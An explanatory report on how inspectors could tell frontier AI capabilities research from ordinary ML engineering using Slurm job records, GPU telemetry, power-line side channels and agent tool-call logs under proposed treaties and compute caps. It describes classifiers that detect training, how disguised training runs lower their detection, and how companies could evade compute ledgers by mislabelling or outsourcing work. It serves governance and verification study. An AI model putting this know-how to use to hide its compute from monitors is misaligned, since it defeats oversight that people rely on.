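# Telling Frontier AI Capabilities Research from Ordinary Machine Learning Engineering in Job and Tool-Call Records

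## What the records contain and why anyone would sort them

Frontier AI capabilities research is work meant to make the most advanced AI models more capable, through better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. Ordinary machine learning (ML) engineering means building, adapting, testing and serving ML products without trying to advance that frontier. The two look alike from outside. They run on the same chips under the same scheduling software, and one engineer may do both in a single week. Both leave records of computing jobs, hardware behaviour and, increasingly, the actions of AI agents. Under some proposed AI rules, an inspector would have to read these records and decide which ones come from frontier research.

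The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred experts, describes the stages of making a model. Developers first collect and clean data. Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Next they fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a task or a style of behaviour. Fine-tuning needs less computing but a lot of human labour, and developers alternate it with evaluation, in which they test what the model can do. Finally, they serve the finished model, which means running it to answer users' requests.

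In practice the stages overlap. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually open account of six models built at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Pretraining took most of the compute for the largest model, so the team settled the main choices beforehand in small experiments, and it ran evaluations from beginning to end. The release lists 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints (copies of a model's parameters saved during training). Some of the compute went to running other models to produce synthetic text, which made up about 10 trillion of the tokens, or word fragments, in the pretraining data. Running a model to get outputs is called inference, and it includes data generation and test runs as well as serving. A firm that adapts somebody else's model to handle insurance claims does many of the same tasks on a smaller scale.

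### Rules that would stop research and spare products

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could go on using today's AI. Because better algorithms and data can improve capabilities without more compute, the draft also restricts research, which has no comparable unit for inspectors to count.

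Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could verify compliance with a research ban. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capabilities research but could, for instance, continue to serve existing models. Verification here means, as in Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

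Scher describes three kinds of violator. The first is a covert state project that is highly competent at security and may run in a secret data center. The second is an established AI company that is known to the authorities, very good at AI development and generally law-abiding. The third is rogue academics and other researchers who have few resources and may act from ideology. Sorting records is mostly relevant to the established company, because it has declared its chips and can hand over its records. Sorting doesn't help with data centers that inspectors don't know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. It may still catch part of a covert project, since a group with a small hidden cluster would be tempted to do its larger training runs on big, monitored clusters.

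The paper catalogues 28 candidate mechanisms, from whistleblower programs and search warrants to automated review of training code. Several involve reading records. High-risk organizations would keep an auditable account of their computing workloads and code changes, some classifiers would scan the prompts, tool use and outputs of AI models for restricted research, and others would analyze how chips behave. Scher is cautious about the chip classifiers. If a treaty banned all new training, software would only have to tell training from inference, but most realistic definitions of what is restricted would be harder to enforce, and "ease of classification depends on how restrictions are defined." The paper does not recommend a definition.

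The same need arises under milder policies. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed reading that request narrowly, as a call to set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and, once a company crosses one, to steer its computing toward inference, new applications and safety work. Under such a policy, governments would have to recognize ordinary engineering to encourage it. IFP worries that without better verification technology, governments would have to resort to large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers, which would turn pacing into a pause. That technology is immature, and by IFP's account barely 50 people in the world work on it.

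### A scheduler row, five seconds of telemetry and a tool call

The examples below are all invented. The first is a job record, the scheduler's entry for one computing task. Its field names come from Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use.

| Field | Value (invented) |
|---|---|
| JobID | 418207_3 |
| User / Account | rlind / lang-models |
| JobName | run_b |
| AllocTRES | cpu=96, gres/gpu=8, mem=1000G, node=1 |
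| Start | 2026-10-14T21:04:10 |
| End | 2026-10-15T03:16:52 |
| Elapsed | 06:12:42 |
| State / ExitCode | COMPLETED / 0:0 |
| SubmitLine | sbatch --array=0-11 train.sh |
| WorkDir | /home/rlind/exp |

This row shows that the job held eight AI chips for a little over six hours, or about 50 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip occupied for one hour), and ended without an error. The suffix "_3" and the submit line show that it was one of twelve tasks that rlind launched with a single command. The row doesn't show what train.sh does, and the job name is whatever the user typed. According to the manual page for SchedMD's *sacct*, the command that prints these entries, Slurm can reproduce the batch script only if the site has turned on a setting to store it, and the job's environment variables need a separate setting.

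In *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) studied 500,000 Slurm jobs from an AI cluster at Harvard. They found that they could not use the scheduler's data to predict throughput across the cluster, because the data recorded how a job had used a GPU but not what workload it had run. Other operators record more. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) analyses a public trace of 40.5 million records from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, with fields for job type, model type and whether the request was generative. Such fields help narrow down what a job was doing, but a job labelled as training could still be training for a product or for research.

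Telemetry consists of readings from the hardware itself. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine signals once a second through NVIDIA's management library, which makes them available without slowing the chip. Five seconds from one of rlind's eight chips might look like this:

| Signal (all values invented) | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
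|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization (%) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory utilization (%) | 62 | 64 | 48 | 63 | 62 |
| Memory used (MB) | 74,212 | 74,212 | 74,212 | 74,212 | 74,212 |
| Power draw (W) | 668 | 671 | 590 | 674 | 669 |
| Temperature (°C) | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 65 |
| Core clock (MHz) | 1,755 | 1,755 | 1,800 | 1,755 | 1,755 |
| Memory clock (MHz) | 2,619 | 2,619 | 2,619 | 2,619 | 2,619 |
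| Data sent to host (MB/s) | 41 | 39 | 212 | 40 | 42 |
| Data received from host (MB/s) | 118 | 121 | 95 | 119 | 117 |

The readings show that the chip is busy and its memory is nearly full, and that in the third second power dipped while more data went out to the host machine. They contain no code, model parameters or training data. That is part of their appeal for governance, since a company that would never open its source code might still let an outsider see its power draw. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses readings of this kind to separate training from other work with high accuracy, but a great deal of training is ordinary engineering rather than frontier capabilities research.

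Coarser sampling captures even less. On the Harvard cluster, the monitoring software took a reading every 60 seconds, and averages over a whole job included idle minutes while the job's software started up. When Balamurugan and Bush counted only the time a model spent serving requests, average power rose from 132 to 189 watts.

A tool-call record logs one action by an AI agent, a system that works through a task by reading files, editing them and running commands. The field names below follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software reports its own activity, with a time added:

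```
(invented)
time                         2026-10-14T20:58:31
gen_ai.tool.name             edit_file
gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_x81f
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"path": "/home/rlind/exp/train.sh",
                              "old": "--lr 0.0006",
                              "new": "--lr ${LRS[$SLURM_ARRAY_TASK_ID]}"}
gen_ai.tool.call.result      "1 line replaced"
```

The job's twelve tasks are a sweep, a batch of similar jobs that differ in a few chosen settings. Less than six minutes before the job started, an agent changed the script so that each task takes its own learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each training step. This change does not appear in the job record. Even with the edit, we can't tell whether rlind is tuning a spam filter or a new way of training frontier models.

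The rest of a session may help explain a single tool call. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents from public projects on GitHub. A session log contains the developer's prompt, the agent's reasoning text, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the number of tokens used. Sessions with a log average about 46 tool calls, most of them file operations and shell commands, so a single call is a small part of the session. But the instruction file or comment thread that gave the agent its context is often missing from the session's own record and may be hard to extract from the log.

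Many logs hold far less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes it optional to record message content, which includes prompts and tool-call arguments. Richards and colleagues point to another collection of agent logs, TraceLab, whose makers removed prompts, tool inputs and agent output before releasing it. Without those fields, an inspector could learn that an agent edited a file at 20:58 but not what it changed. These omissions matter more as agents do more of the work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect, and notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

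All of this assumes that the records are honest, which is hard to ensure. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets outsiders check it, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. One way to check the registry is to re-run some of the declared workloads in a facility that both sides trust. Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that the owner of the chips cannot switch off the readings or feed in false ones. From here on, this report assumes that these problems have been solved and that the records are complete and genuine, with no missing jobs and no altered readings or logs. A user may still call a job "run_b", so the remaining problem is to work out what the records mean.

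### Two kinds of mistake

If an inspector flags an ordinary job as research (a false positive), the company has to explain the job, perhaps by showing its code to a reviewer, and may have to suspend legal work. If the inspector passes a research job as ordinary (a false negative), research covered by the rule goes undetected.

Reducing a test's false alarms usually makes it miss more real cases, and vice versa. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, so its user can choose the threshold for raising a flag. They expect a regulator looking for covert training to set a low threshold, accepting false alarms in order to catch every run, and a cloud provider to set a higher one to avoid accusing legitimate customers.

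Two measures of false alarms are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary records that a test wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are capabilities research, and it is the measure that matters to someone inspecting the flags. A test can have a very low false positive rate and still have poor precision if the base rate, the share of all records that are capabilities research, is low. Ordinary records then far outnumber research records, so even if the test wrongly flags only a small fraction of them, the false flags can outnumber the correct ones. Similarly, when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, most of those who test positive turn out not to have it.

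The base rate depends on what the inspector counts, since a big pretraining run may be one job among thousands and still take most of a cluster's GPU-hours. It also depends on the rule. Scher guesses informally that a credible criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If that is roughly right, a more effective ban would make research rarer in the records, and any single flag would be more likely to be a false alarm.

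## Where the line between capabilities work and other work is drawn

Inspectors need a definition of research before they can classify a job as research. Defining it by purpose, the obvious choice, is hard to enforce because scheduler records don't include a job's purpose, and a company whose computing budget depends on the label has an incentive to describe its purposes favorably. On November 17, 2026, two pairs of researchers published definitions meant to work despite that incentive. Both pairs want to reduce, but not ban, AI companies' use of compute to improve models, which would leave more compute for uses such as serving customers and safety research.

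### A definition for capping compute

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wanted a standard definition that a law or a voluntary commitment could use. They set three requirements. Cutting the compute used for capabilities activities must substantially slow AI progress. That must remain true when companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label. The definition must also be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

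The last requirement makes an inspector's job easier because the label depends on the kind of work, which records may show, rather than on its eventual effect. Two experts may disagree about whether a new data filter will improve the next model, and nobody can settle that on the day the job runs. They can still agree that testing data filters for a pretraining run is a capabilities activity.

A very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does, meets all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge this but want a narrower one for two reasons. Companies could spend their remaining compute on making AI safer, and outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other work. They are not firmly committed to these two exemptions,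 and suggest dropping one or both if the definition proves hard to apply.

Much depends on what "narrow" means. On a natural reading, narrow product work includes tuning a model to fill in one insurer's claim forms, but not improving the model's reasoning so that every product built on it gets better, even if a product group pays for that work.

Westover and Sheffield would much rather label harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. This fits their concern about companies reframing what they do, because a company can move its compute into any exempt activity that also speeds up progress. Under a cap, mislabeling harmless work does fairly little harm, since the company can still run the job but uses up some of its allowance. Under the ban that Scher considers, the company would have to stop the job. A definition this prone to false positives therefore suits a cap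 better than a ban.

They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, so it hardly matters how the definition classifies them. This works for a cap. If all twelve tasks in rlind's invented sweep ran as long as the one in the job record, they would use about 600 GPU-hours. A company with 100,000 chips uses that much in 22 seconds, so counting the sweep one way or the other would barely change the company's total. The principle is a weaker guide to what drives progress, because a small experiment can turn up a better algorithm. Under research restrictions like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an inspector couldn't ignore rlind's sweep.

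### A ledger of every GPU-hour

The proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) starts with each company logging all its compute in GPU-hours, sorting the entries into capabilities and other work, and publishing the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's task into two parts. The first is confirming that the compute auditors can see follows the claimed allocation, which includes checking how the work is labelled. The second is confirming that there is no hidden compute.

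Every log entry would give the type of chip, the time window and the GPU-hours. The other fields depend on the type of workload:

| Workload | Who ran it | What it ran | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
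| Internal inference | Internal key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training; AI R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript | Workloads it monitors |

The company would not log transcripts for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which it promises not to store what they send.

This is much more than Slurm records by default. For rlind's job, an inspector would have the training code, the datasets and, if an agent launched the job, a pointer to that agent. The pointers matter because a coding agent's inference can look the same whether it is fixing a billing page or running experiments, and the jobs it launches help distinguish the two. There is still no field for purpose, so human reviewers and AI classifiers would have to infer it from the code, data and pointers.

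Under Dean and Larsen's basic rule, compute belongs on the capabilities side if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the same work also helps safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable AIs, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact wording isn't that important as long as a company can't use its supposedly non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

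The proposal's wording varies, though. It defines non-capabilities R&D as R&D with "minimal" capabilities side effects, but requires internal inference for safety to have no "significant" ones. So a project that improves the model slightly is capabilities work under the basic rule but may be exempt under the category definitions, and a reviewer would need to know which standard to apply. This ambiguity matters less because the proposal defines capabilities R&D as all R&D that doesn't qualify for the exemption, so a doubtful job counts as capabilities R&D by default. That matches Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives.

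Dean and Larsen illustrate a disclosure with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse and 4% for other R&D. Another 7% is idle, which covers spare chips, downtime and racks not yet in use. The last 2% also serves customers, but Dean and Larsen count it as capabilities R&D, bringing that total to 66%, because the company later trains on this traffic, either directly or after paraphrasing it.

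Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the same company after it has slowed down. Capabilities work takes 20%, customers get 51%, and misuse classifiers and other R&D get 11% each. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

With a cap that tight, a company that relabelled 4% of its compute as other R&D could exceed its allowance by more than a quarter. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone explicitly lying. The disclosure they propose would therefore describe a random sample of perhaps 30 supposedly non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. If the draws are independent, a mislabelled project that uses a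 tenth of the compute in that pool has about a 96% chance of appearing in the sample, while one that uses a hundredth has about a 26% chance. Even when a mislabelled project is sampled, a reader still has to recognize it as capabilities work.

Dean and Larsen's percentages are only an example, but Anthropic had measured its own operations two months earlier. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of AI-led research and of how well it oversees its agents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company explained its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements, and that it called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is a good reason to count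 GPU-hours, but the count doesn't show what they were used for. Two labs could both count accurately and still report shares that can't be compared if one classifies evaluations as safety and the other as research.

Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. It produced the snapshot before any cap applied, when it had less to gain from a favourable label than it would under the schemes above. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could then question an engineer about a doubtful project, which may be more useful than adding another field to the log.

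### What research statisticians do

Governments have faced a version of this problem for decades, because they count research spending and often subsidize it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for such statistics, gives five tests in its *Frascati Manual 2015*. Research must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

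The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual, explains how these five tests apply to software. A software project has to pass all of them to count as R&D. It is novel if it is meant to produce knowledge that is new to the industry, so copying or customizing existing software fails. It is creative if it involves pursuing ideas that aren't obvious. It is uncertain if, for scientific or technical reasons, nobody could take the outcome for granted at the start; doubts about whether customers will buy the product don't count. It is systematic if it has a plan, a budget and records. It is transferable if it leaves something that others in the organization can reuse, even if the project failed.

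A log that records saved code, versioned datasets and a planned series of runs is good evidence that work is systematic and reproducible. But a well-run serving team leaves the same evidence, so testing for these two qualities does little to separate research from engineering.

Most cases turn on the other three tests, which the OECD expects to need considerable thought. To judge novelty, a reviewer has to compare the code with what the rest of the industry already knows. Uncertainty depends on what the engineers knew before they started. A string of failed runs may mean that they were exploring an open question, or that someone repeatedly mistyped a file path. According to British tax guidance, which the annex summarizes, a technical problem is more plausibly uncertain if computer scientists are publishing papers on it at the time. An inspector with access to the code could check whether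 such papers exist.

Even if applied perfectly, the tests would pick out the wrong set of jobs for an AI rule. The Australian government's guidance on its R&D tax incentive describes a fictional company that trains a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. The company doesn't know in advance which variables will work, so it trains and tests the model on different combinations. This can qualify as R&D, though it does nothing to advance frontier AI. But a lab that trains a much larger model by an established method might struggle to show that its work is novel, even though "training more capable AIs" is one of Dean and Larsen's central examples of capabilities work.

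Automation creates a further problem for these tests. The OECD points out that it can make the steps of a machine learning project routine, which may call into question whether they still count as R&D. By that logic, a lab would have less research to report as it handed more of its research over to AI agents, but policies for pacing automated AI research need it to report more.

The statisticians' practice of judging whole projects is still useful. Under the draft annex, routine software work counts as R&D if it is necessary to an R&D project, and the company should divide the cost if the software also serves other purposes. A routine data-cleaning job can then get the same label as the model that uses its data. This works only if the records connect jobs to projects, but rlind's account name, "lang-models", at best identifies a group of users.

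A project's classification can also change over time. According to *Defining Experimental Development* (2019), experimental development is one stage of product development, and it ends when the five tests no longer apply. The same training script could count as research in March and routine production by June, even if its code hasn't changed.

Some companies refuse to separate research costs from other costs. Amazon told US financial regulators that it designs, develops and maintains new and existing products at the same time, and that any dividing line between them "would be imprecise". The OECD treats this as a sign of a wider reporting problem.

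Tax authorities often deal with companies that pass routine work off as research to collect a subsidy, so they have reason to exclude doubtful costs. A company under a compute cap would instead want to pass research off as routine work. Westover and Sheffield's preference for including doubtful cases makes sense in that setting, because an inspector who excluded them, as a tax office would, could miss the research the cap is meant to limit.

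### Five cases

The rules agree about many jobs. Under both Westover and Sheffield's rule and Dean and Larsen's, a large pretraining run meant to produce the company's best model is capabilities work, and answering customers' questions is not, provided the company doesn't train on that traffic. The cases below are harder. The verdicts on them are based on each rule's general wording, and a reviewer could dispute several.

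| Case | Westover and Sheffield | Dean and Larsen | Frascati tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for one customer | Exempt if narrow | Unclear | Usually not R&D |
| Making serving cheaper | Probably counts | Counts | R&D if the method is new |
| Building an evaluation | Exempt if it is narrow safety work | Depends on its use | R&D if it helps resolve a technical question |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts for a general model | Counts | Depends on the project |
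| Safety training that improves the model | Probably counts | Counts under the basic rule | R&D if new, whatever the aim |

Suppose an AI company fine-tunes its model to handle one insurer's claims. The US survey of business R&D, which the OECD quotes, does not count adapting a product to a specific client as R&D unless the work adds knowledge that significantly improves the base program. For Westover and Sheffield, this looks like narrow product development. Dean and Larsen have no product development category, so the job has to go into one of their two kinds of R&D. The tuned model handles claims better, which is literally a positive effect on capabilities, but a sensible reviewer would probably call the effect minimal and let the job pass.

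The exception in the US survey suggests checking the records for later jobs that load the tuned checkpoint or reuse the dataset. If there are none, the work was probably only for the insurer, but if the company's next general model trains on the same examples, the job was also part of developing that model.

Some engineering work halves the chip time needed to answer each request. This benefits customers, but it also benefits the company's own coding agents and data-generation jobs if they run on the same software. The work therefore probably isn't narrow enough for Westover and Sheffield's exemption, even though a product team may have asked for it. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, identifies this gap in even its strictest option, which would let companies use their compute only to serve customers but would not stop people from making inference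 more efficient.

This case also challenges the idea that low-compute work is negligible. The experiments might take a few thousand GPU-hours, but in Dean and Larsen's example company, where serving takes 21% of compute once the reused traffic is included, halving the compute needed for serving would free about a tenth of all the company's chips. A cap would stop the company from moving those chips into capabilities research, but each GPU-hour of inference inside the cap would now produce twice as much. Under the Frascati tests, whether the work counts as R&D depends on how the engineers did it. Applying a known compression method is routine, but under British guidance a novel algorithm with a significant gain in capability can be R&D.

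**Building an evaluation.** A safety team can use a set of hacking problems to find out whether a model is dangerous, and a research team can use the same set to decide which of two training recipes to keep. The code may be identical. Dean and Larsen put evaluations under internal inference, which they divide into capabilities and safety according to side effects. British tax officials have a more concrete rule for software. They count testing as research when its results feed back into development, but not when it only confirms that a finished product works. A log could provide evidence of such feedback if it shows the same owner repeatedly running an evaluation, changing the training code and starting another run.

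Evaluations can also become training material. One invented entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log pairs a script named "evals.py" with a dataset named "rl-envs-v2". The dataset's name suggests reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. An evaluation also has tasks and a scoring method, so a company can easily turn it into a training environment. An inspector who exempted an evaluation when it was built would need to check later how the company used it.

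Dean and Larsen list data generation as a central capabilities activity, and it can be done at very large scale, as with K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The OECD counts data preparation of any kind as R&D only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. If a company generates millions of questions and answers for both a customer-support bot and its next general model, the OECD would have it leave out costs that also serve ongoing business needs. Dean and Larsen would count the whole job, because under their definition a mixed benefit is enough.

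The field that records whether inference feeds into training would settle many of these cases, but the answer can change. A company might generate data this year, before a rule applies, and train on it next year. The AI Futures Project warns about such stockpiling. It also describes how a company could get around the log by having an outside firm generate the data and send it back. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer traffic at all. Dean and Larsen allow such training and count it, which gives the company more options but requires someone to trace the data.

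**Safety training that also improves the model.** Suppose a lab trains its model to admit when it has failed at a task. The model deceives its users less, and it also becomes a better coding agent because it stops building on broken work. The Frascati tests can't determine whether this training is safety or capabilities work, since new research of either kind is R&D. The training counts as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's basic rule, but it might not under their category definitions if the improvement is small enough.

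*Defining alignment research*, an essay on work to make AI systems act as people intend, raises a deeper objection to sorting work by its effects. It argues that great research often connects distant fields in ways that only become apparent along the way, as Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles about all life. If that is right, a reviewer who labels a safety job on the day it runs is partly guessing at its effects.

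The strict rule also has a drawback for safety. Larsen and Dean's slowed-down company gives 11% of its compute to non-capabilities R&D, up from 4%, and safety research is meant to benefit. But if any improvement to the model makes a project count as capabilities work, much of the lab's practical safety training has to come out of its capabilities allowance. Labs would then have a reason to prefer safety work that doesn't make their models more useful, which may not be the most valuable kind.

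The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and it proposes a policy that avoids having to separate them. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25%, on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mostly check that the work had been published. The minimum could start at about 5%, low enough for the policy to remain viable even if all of that compute went to capabilities. However, companies may keep their best code and algorithms out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models that matter most.

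## What hardware readings can tell: training, inference or neither

Hardware readings are the coarsest evidence an inspector might have. They can usually show whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing neither. Rules on capabilities research depend on a different distinction, between that research and ordinary machine learning engineering, and the two distinctions only partly overlap.

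### Why training looks different from inference

When a language model runs, the chip passes each token through the model's layers. This is called the forward pass, and it makes up nearly all of inference. Training adds two stages. In the backward pass, the chip calculates gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error. In the optimizer update, it uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.

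The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A typical layer needs one matrix multiplication going forward, to compute its output, and two going backward, to compute gradients for its inputs and its weights (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-PowerTrace*). For a model with N parameters, that is roughly 2N FLOP per token forward and 4N backward, so training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. The ratio is lower for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, because the chip can skip most of the weight gradients.

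Rahman and Tajdari point out that training must use about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, but a power meter doesn't show how many tokens were processed. Wang and colleagues found that both fine-tuning and serving draw more power as the load grows, until the chip nears its limit. After that, extra work takes more time instead of more power, so a busy server and a busy training job can have similar average power draw.

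High memory use doesn't prove that a chip is training either. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision needs 16 gigabytes for its parameters. Training also stores gradients and the optimizer's state, usually two running averages per parameter, which brings the total to about 128 gigabytes in a common setup. But an inference server can also fill its spare memory with a cache for the requests in progress.

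The timing of the work is more distinctive. In a large training run, many chips work through a batch of data and then exchange gradients before the next step. They all wait for the slowest chip, so their power draw rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle from published measurements. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second, computing fills 55 to 80 percent of it, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange.

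During serving, by contrast, the chip first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, in a short burst of high power. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which takes longer and draws less power because the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Users' requests arrive irregularly and overlap, which tends to blur any rhythm in the power readings but doesn't always eliminate it. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests finished and were replaced at similar times, and power rose and fell in a regular cycle.

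### Nine signals, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier could use such differences. They collected the nine signals described earlier from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data center chip. The 867 training runs included small image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations.

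They cut the readings into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long for the main results, and calculated 166 statistics for each, including average power, the change in memory use and how strongly a signal repeated itself. A random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees, then classified each window.

The version proposed for deployment works in two stages. The first checks whether the chip is doing machine learning and, if so, the second checks whether it is training. The second stage uses only the shape and timing of the signals, not absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, because otherwise it might just learn how much power a particular chip or model tends to draw.

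The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else, with a precision of 97.4%. These figures cover 1,396 runs, so they appear to include 421 deliberately disguised training runs. On undisguised workloads alone, a classifier trained on all but one workload averaged 97.6% on the one left out. Detection stayed high for most disguises but fell sharply for a few that the classifier had not been trained on.

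An inspector shouldn't expect the same precision on a real cluster. More than 60% of the runs in the experiment were training. When a large number of jobs are checked and most are ordinary, even a 3% false positive rate produces many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari also acknowledge gaps in their workloads, including servers with many simultaneous users, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics. Ordinary companies do a lot of this work. None of the experiments used more than eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

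A classifier's accuracy also depends on which chips it learned from. A classifier that learned from one model of data center chip consistently scored above 90% on another, but one that learned from a consumer chip often scored below 50% on data center chips. Learning from a mix of hardware largely solved this. When the classifier learned from eight GPU models and was tested on undisguised runs from the ninth, it scored at least 99% every time. A regulator would therefore need examples from a range of chips, but perhaps not from every new one.

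Rahman and Tajdari also tested a simpler rule based on arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Training tends to fall within a certain range, but 101 of the 286 non-training setups they tried on an H100 (35%) also fell within it. Prompt processing was an especially close match because it also handles many tokens in parallel. This overlap is why their classifier needs to follow a workload over time.

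### Measuring the current from outside

A chip's operator may control the software that reports the chip's readings. An inspector could avoid relying on that software by attaching a sensor to the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a single H200, a data center GPU, and measured the current ten million times a second.

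The study used 930 undisguised five-second traces, recorded from 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads classed as non-AI. A random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the optimizer update, which is limited by memory speed, before the next forward pass. The extremely fast sampling mattered little, since accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256.

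The categories were narrower than their names suggest. Every training trace came from fine-tuning, including 170 traces of LoRA, and the team set up the jobs so that each trace contained at least one complete optimizer update. Every inference trace came from prompt processing, with no token generation. The "non-AI" workloads included matrix multiplication, convolution and softmax (which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities), each running on its own. AI models are built from these operations, so if an engineer timed a faster version of one for a frontier model, that work could be labeled "non-AI".

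Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on an H200, but to check whether the chip was doing what its operator had declared. A classifier learned only from recordings of permitted work (idling, prompt processing and token generation) and flagged anything that looked different. Across 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training hidden alongside inference. On a separate test day, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time.

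An alarm in this system means the work is undeclared, whether or not it is training. The monitor raised an alarm almost continuously during non-AI work that the operator hadn't declared. It also flagged every window of a training run that discarded its updates and so never changed the model. The classifier flagged all prompt processing when Kimpson left it out of the recordings of permitted work.

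This approach suits a data center that repeats a few kinds of work. At a company whose engineers try new jobs every day, someone would have to record each new kind of permitted work or investigate the alarms it sets off. Even familiar work can look different from day to day. A classifier based on about four minutes of token generation from one day flagged 29% of token generation on other days.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled all the prompt processing as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4% of it. The first result is striking because prompt processing was the only kind of inference in either classifier's training data. Kimpson's model was much smaller, with 168 million parameters, and the recordings differed in other ways, so this isn't a fair test of which method is better. But the results suggest that a classifier with 97%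 accuracy on one collection of traces may be less accurate on another, even on the same type of GPU.

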